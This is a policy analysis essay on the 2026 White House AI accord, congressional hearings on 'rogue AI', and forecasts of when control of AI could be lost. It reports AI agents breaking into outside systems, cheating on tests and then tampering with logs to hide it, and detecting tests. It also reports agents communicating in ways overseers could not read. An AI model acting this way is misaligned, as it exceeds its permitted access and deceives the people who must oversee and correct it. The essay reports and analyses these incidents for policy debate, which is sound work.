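That day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president of OpenAI and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft did not sign. Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general, not to systems that surpass humans.

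The accord is under 400 words long. Mascellino sets out its four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from these groups and oversees the fixes

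The first commitment matters most for loss of control. Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers want. Companies should also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that fits what happened at Hugging Face.

The accord does not specify whose intentions count. No developer intends for criminals to hack with its model, so the phrase could cover ordinary misuse as well. But the phrase most naturally includes a model that breaks in on its own when read alongside the commitment to monitor alignment. None of the administration's main AI policies in 2025 had addressed models breaking in on their own.

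Hacking is the only unintended behavior that the accord singles out. If a model deceived its developer or copied itself to another of the company's own servers, that would have to count as an alignment problem. Companies must decide for themselves how to measure alignment and how bad a result has to be before they stop training.

### Can the companies police themselves?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and safety advocates replied that morally binding is not the same as enforceable (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*).

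Even some of the signatories sounded cautious. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", according to AFP. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it "a start" when speaking to reporters. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

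Trump gave two reasons for not going further. He said there would be no second place in the race with China. He also said, according to Duball, that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The models are hard to examine, and a regulator without expert staff would probably achieve little. But this is an odd argument for an accord that relies on outside auditors. If outsiders can examine the models well enough to audit a company's controls, the government could hire such people too, as CAISI already has.

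A company that expects lawsuits and nervous investors has some motive to be careful even if no law requires it. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

The best evidence against relying on this motive also appeared on September 29, when the New York Times reported, as Basu recounts, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee could help with this kind of failure by giving internal teams someone besides the executives to report to, but only if directors are willing to overrule management in the middle of a race.

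Rugaber and colleagues quoted Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, as saying that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race would reduce the risks. Pascal and Bessent both saw a role for liability, which the accord does not provide. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply, and said that an audit will not stop such incidents. He added that voluntary codes cannot simply be dismissed, especially when calls for regulation are growing.

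Barbry's view seems about right. The accord gives critics a public promise to hold companies to, and the commitments could still become law, though it is unclear whether they will. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, said that advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball.

### The Super Intelligence Force sets dates

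The accord originally had no deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was responsible for setting them. On October 15, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter. It has 120 days to produce a report, which would be due in mid-February 2027 if the period began on October 15.

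On December 3, the task force met the six signatories and agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance.

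These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, since anyone can ask in January who its auditor is. They are less useful for judging whether the controls work. Stan reported on December 6 that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very low standard.

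The White House also changed the accord's wording slightly. Its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls are to ensure that models do not access systems in "unexpected ways", where the accord says unintended. This may just be loose drafting, but the accord's word is the better fit after a summer of break-ins, when a company could expect its models to try to get out of a test without wanting them to.

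### The four tests in 2026

The administration came closer to naming the risk than it had in 2025. The June order did not mention models acting on their own, but Trump signed the accord, whose phrase about unintended hacking covers the most visible form of loss of control. In his own remarks, however, he spoke of human wrongdoers, telling reporters that the authorities would "nab" those who did not use the models for good.

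Measurement improved mostly for hacking ability. The NSA's benchmark should let the government measure how well a model can break into a system, which matters for any agent that might escape. It does not show whether the model would break in without being asked. To find that out, the administration is relying on AI companies and the auditors those companies hire, neither of which has a stated duty to publish its findings.

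The administration required its own national security agencies to keep their AI systems controllable, but it placed no comparable legal duty on developers. Its suspension order to Anthropic concerned a model's hacking abilities. Agents escaping from tests were a much larger problem, but their escapes led only to promises.

No official document gives a timeline for a more serious loss of control, though the question came up at a Senate hearing the day after the accord was signed. Still, the administration asked companies to have controls in place within about four months of signing, which suggests it did not see unintended hacking as a distant problem. Such hacking had already happened several times by then.

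## What have witnesses told Congress about when control could be lost?

Witnesses have given Congress dates for powerful AI, but almost none for loss of control. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the day after AI executives signed the White House Accord, two witnesses thought companies might automate AI research by about the end of 2028. Neither estimated the probability that people would lose control as a result, although one feared that if agents went astray again "in a year or two", developers might not notice in time.

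Hearings tend to mix three different forecasts:

- when AI will match people at most intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI)
- when AI systems will do AI research with little or no human help
- when people could lose control of an AI system

An AI system could run a research laboratory and still be worse than people at many other jobs. An agent can escape a poorly guarded test without being able to run a laboratory or match people at those jobs, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. Evidence for one of these forecasts is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others.

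### Warnings before the break-ins

Senators were hearing about extreme risks from AI by July 2023, when a Judiciary subcommittee took statements from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risks.

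Timing came up more directly at a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control, according to the transcript (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually everything. He described this second race as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems.

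Beall admitted that nobody knew when AGI would arrive. He cited what he called the San Francisco consensus, that very advanced AI may come sooner than anyone is prepared for. This is weak evidence because it is a general feeling with no date attached. His request that Congress create a classified program to measure the risk of loss of control was more useful, since such a program would be worth having whether the danger is two or twenty years away.

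Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, came closest to arguing against short timelines. He said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how the competition over AI would develop. He also warned that the United States could fail by giving in to its fears and slowing down until China overtook it. But uncertainty about timing is different from a belief that there is plenty of time, because it leaves open the possibility of trouble in the next few years.

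The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked a good question about the strategic surprise that automated research might cause.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

The September 2026 hearing was about AI agents attacking computer systems, according to its full title on the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) page. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley invited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who declined.

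Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, focused on what had already happened. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wrote that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do.

Painter testified that OpenAI's agents found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). They tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. The agents on the shared message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Painter called the Hugging Face intrusion an "offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal.

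This makes the incident more worrying than a simple break-in. Part of losing control of a system is failing to notice what it is doing, and these agents were trying to keep people from noticing. Investigators found out, but the attempt shows that models would try such things without being asked, which the government's 2024 tests had left open.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators that leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Apollo studies what it calls scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing other goals.

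One exchange at the hearing was about chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers, which developers read to check what the model is doing. Liu reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers studying one OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand.

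Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical fix. Developers could train other models to translate, but he called that "a very brittle solution". Developers would have to trust the translating model, which might have the same problem.

The most specific forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He put the chance that this automation succeeds by the end of 2028 at about 50%, which he called a personal guess.

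Neither Roll Call nor Liu reports any witness defending long timelines. LaCasse writes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses mostly agreed that AI would advance beyond its developers' ability to control it. But Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo all lead organizations that study dangerous AI, so their agreement doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe. The other two witnesses, the law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, were there to discuss liability and infrastructure.

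Gaudette was more cautious about AI's present abilities. He said AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". In his example, an AI system helped someone attack the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. It directed the attacker to the network that ran the utility's equipment, then tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This was misuse by a human attacker, so the defense that worked doesn't show whether developers can control their own agents.

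| Hearing | Witness | What the witness forecast | Date or probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, June 2025 | Mahnken | The general course of AI | None; prediction may be impossible | Cannot be scored |
| Same | Beall | AGI and other very advanced AI | No date; perhaps sooner than anyone is prepared for | Too vague to score |
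| Senate subcommittee, September 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 | Open, with about two years left |
| Same | Kokotajlo | Misbehavior that people notice too late | A fear for "a year or two" ahead; no probability | Open |
| Same | Hobbhahn, reported by Liu | Automated AI research | Possible within two years | Open until about September 2028 |
| Same | Hobbhahn, reported by Liu | Reasoning that people cannot fully read | Already seen the year before | Observed in one OpenAI model |

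### How strong is the case for short timelines?

The best argument that control could be lost soon is that AI's contribution to AI research is already large and growing fast. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) gives two measurements of Anthropic's Claude models. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude also leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026.

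Hobbhahn also mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that produced a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The result is impressive evidence about reasoning but less direct evidence about running a laboratory, because no equivalent of a proof checker can confirm that a research program is worth pursuing.

People who expect a longer wait can point out that if Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research, humans still lead most of it, and the first quarter may have been the easiest to hand over. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to measure than how fast code runs. Experiments also take time on scarce chips, however quickly an AI system thinks of them.

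Engineers have a standard formula for this kind of bottleneck, known as Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose AI takes over half the work and does it instantly. The other half still takes as long as before, so the project only doubles in speed. Even if AI takes over 90% of the work, the project is only ten times faster. The last few tasks that need people therefore limit the overall speedup, and a laboratory can automate most of its work without causing explosive progress.

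Evidence from late 2026 suggests that these bottlenecks are real but easing. Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If AI assistance alone explained the doubling, it would have cut working time by at least half. Extra staff and chips could account for some of the speedup, so AI may have saved less time than that.

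Failed predictions are the other main reason for doubt. David Sacks argued in 2025 that forecasts of a rapid takeoff had already proved wrong, but forecasts have since fared better. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026 that recent gains in ability fit long-term trends and that a benchmark forecast from early 2025 had turned out largely right (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

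People choose benchmark tasks because they are easy to score, so a good forecast of benchmark results could still be a poor forecast of automated research. Even so, the case for automation within a few years looks considerably stronger than it did when Beall testified, and Kokotajlo's 50% is a defensible guess.

### From capable AI to lost control

Even if research is automated soon, loss of control may not follow soon, because at least two more things have to go wrong. The AI systems must pursue something their developers don't want, and the developers must fail to notice or stop them.

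If we start with Kokotajlo's 50% and assume, for illustration, a 40% chance of the first failure once research is automated and then a 50% chance of the second, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If the two invented figures are 80% and 90% instead, the chance is 36%. Two people can therefore agree about when AI research will be automated and still disagree by a factor of more than three about the danger.

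Kokotajlo spent much of his testimony arguing, in effect, that both figures are high. He said that once companies automate research, people will be like a board of directors at a firm staffed entirely by AI, relying on AI-written explanations of what is going on. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as admitting that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

He then gave three reasons why developers will find it harder to notice misbehavior. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Their chains of thought are becoming less informative. And they are becoming so good at hacking that they may be able to cover up the evidence.

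Kokotajlo makes an important point about tests but overstates it in predicting that behavior in evaluations will soon provide almost no evidence about behavior in new situations. Developers can still learn something when a model misbehaves in a test, but a clean result becomes less informative. In the July break-in, for example, the agents involved had apparently gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, according to Kokotajlo.

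AI models' reasoning seems to be getting harder for people to read. In a letter to Altman on September 9, 2026, Connecticut Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was even less auditable than earlier ones and more prone to deception. This trend is partly a choice, because a company could accept a somewhat weaker model in exchange for one it can check. Hobbhahn asked Congress to require human-readable reasoning.

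The strongest reply to Kokotajlo is that people did discover what the agents had done, and developers can learn from it. Even without solving the whole problem of alignment, they can cut off internet access during tests, add monitors and give agents fewer permissions.

That reply depends on knowing how many incidents there have been, but outsiders know only about those that were both detected and disclosed. Kokotajlo said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, and had given it six days on site. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, recounts Reuters' finding that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

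Loss of control could also come before research is automated, because an agent can escape without being able to design its successor. Forecasts of when research will be automated are therefore a poor guide to smaller losses of control, which had already begun in 2026, but they are more relevant to irreversible ones.

### Would China pause?

The senators talked more about China than about when control could be lost. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said more bluntly, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

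Gallego doubted this, arguing that a country that severely restricts the internet and social media was unlikely to let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy.

Gallego has a good point about motives, since a government obsessed with control has good reason to fear software that escapes it. But wanting control doesn't guarantee it, as OpenAI found, and Beijing could restrict agents in public while its labs kept building more capable ones. A deal is therefore more plausible, but it isn't safe to assume there will be one. Beall had already suggested in 2025 that Washington hold a narrow dialogue with Beijing, with ways to verify compliance, if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent.

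Kokotajlo thought that slowing American research could also slow China's, according to LaCasse. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models. The chairman of the House committee, John Moolenaar, had complained in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of American systems.

Kokotajlo's proposal was also milder than a pause. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10%. The companies could use the rest to serve customers and do safety research. This would weaken the objection that a slowdown sacrifices the economic benefits of AI, though enforcing it would require inspecting the companies' computers.

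### The bills

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to act on these warnings. Krishnamoorthi told the House committee in June 2025 that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Nobody yet has a test that could show whether a system is aligned with human values.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a program to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, those could include loss of control, foreign adversaries turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market.

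The bill thus treats loss of control as a separate risk from misuse and requires a government department to assess it. This is close to what Beall requested, and it would fill the gap left when the Commerce Department dropped autonomy from its testing priorities in 2025. The list is very broad, though. Testing whether a model evades its operators is different work from estimating its effect on wages, and a single program might do both poorly.

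Hawley's newer proposal with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack other systems. Hawley also wants users to be liable if they deploy agents recklessly. Ohm went further at the hearing and recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for serious harm even if nobody can prove it was careless.

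Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would go as far as causing human extinction, according to LaCasse. The bill makes sense even without that certainty, because agents have already done damage that a court could put a dollar value on. But its penalties, like the liability that Treasury Secretary Bessent favors, would help much less in a disaster too costly for any company to cover.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Irwin reports that in early September 2026 they announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders also arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the researchers Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

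The ban depends on timing more than the other proposals do. If superintelligence is decades away, a ban would do little harm or good for now. If companies are about to automate the research that leads to it, the ban would have to take effect while systems are still less capable than the ones it forbids. Regulators would need a measurable warning sign, such as the share of a laboratory's research that AI leads.
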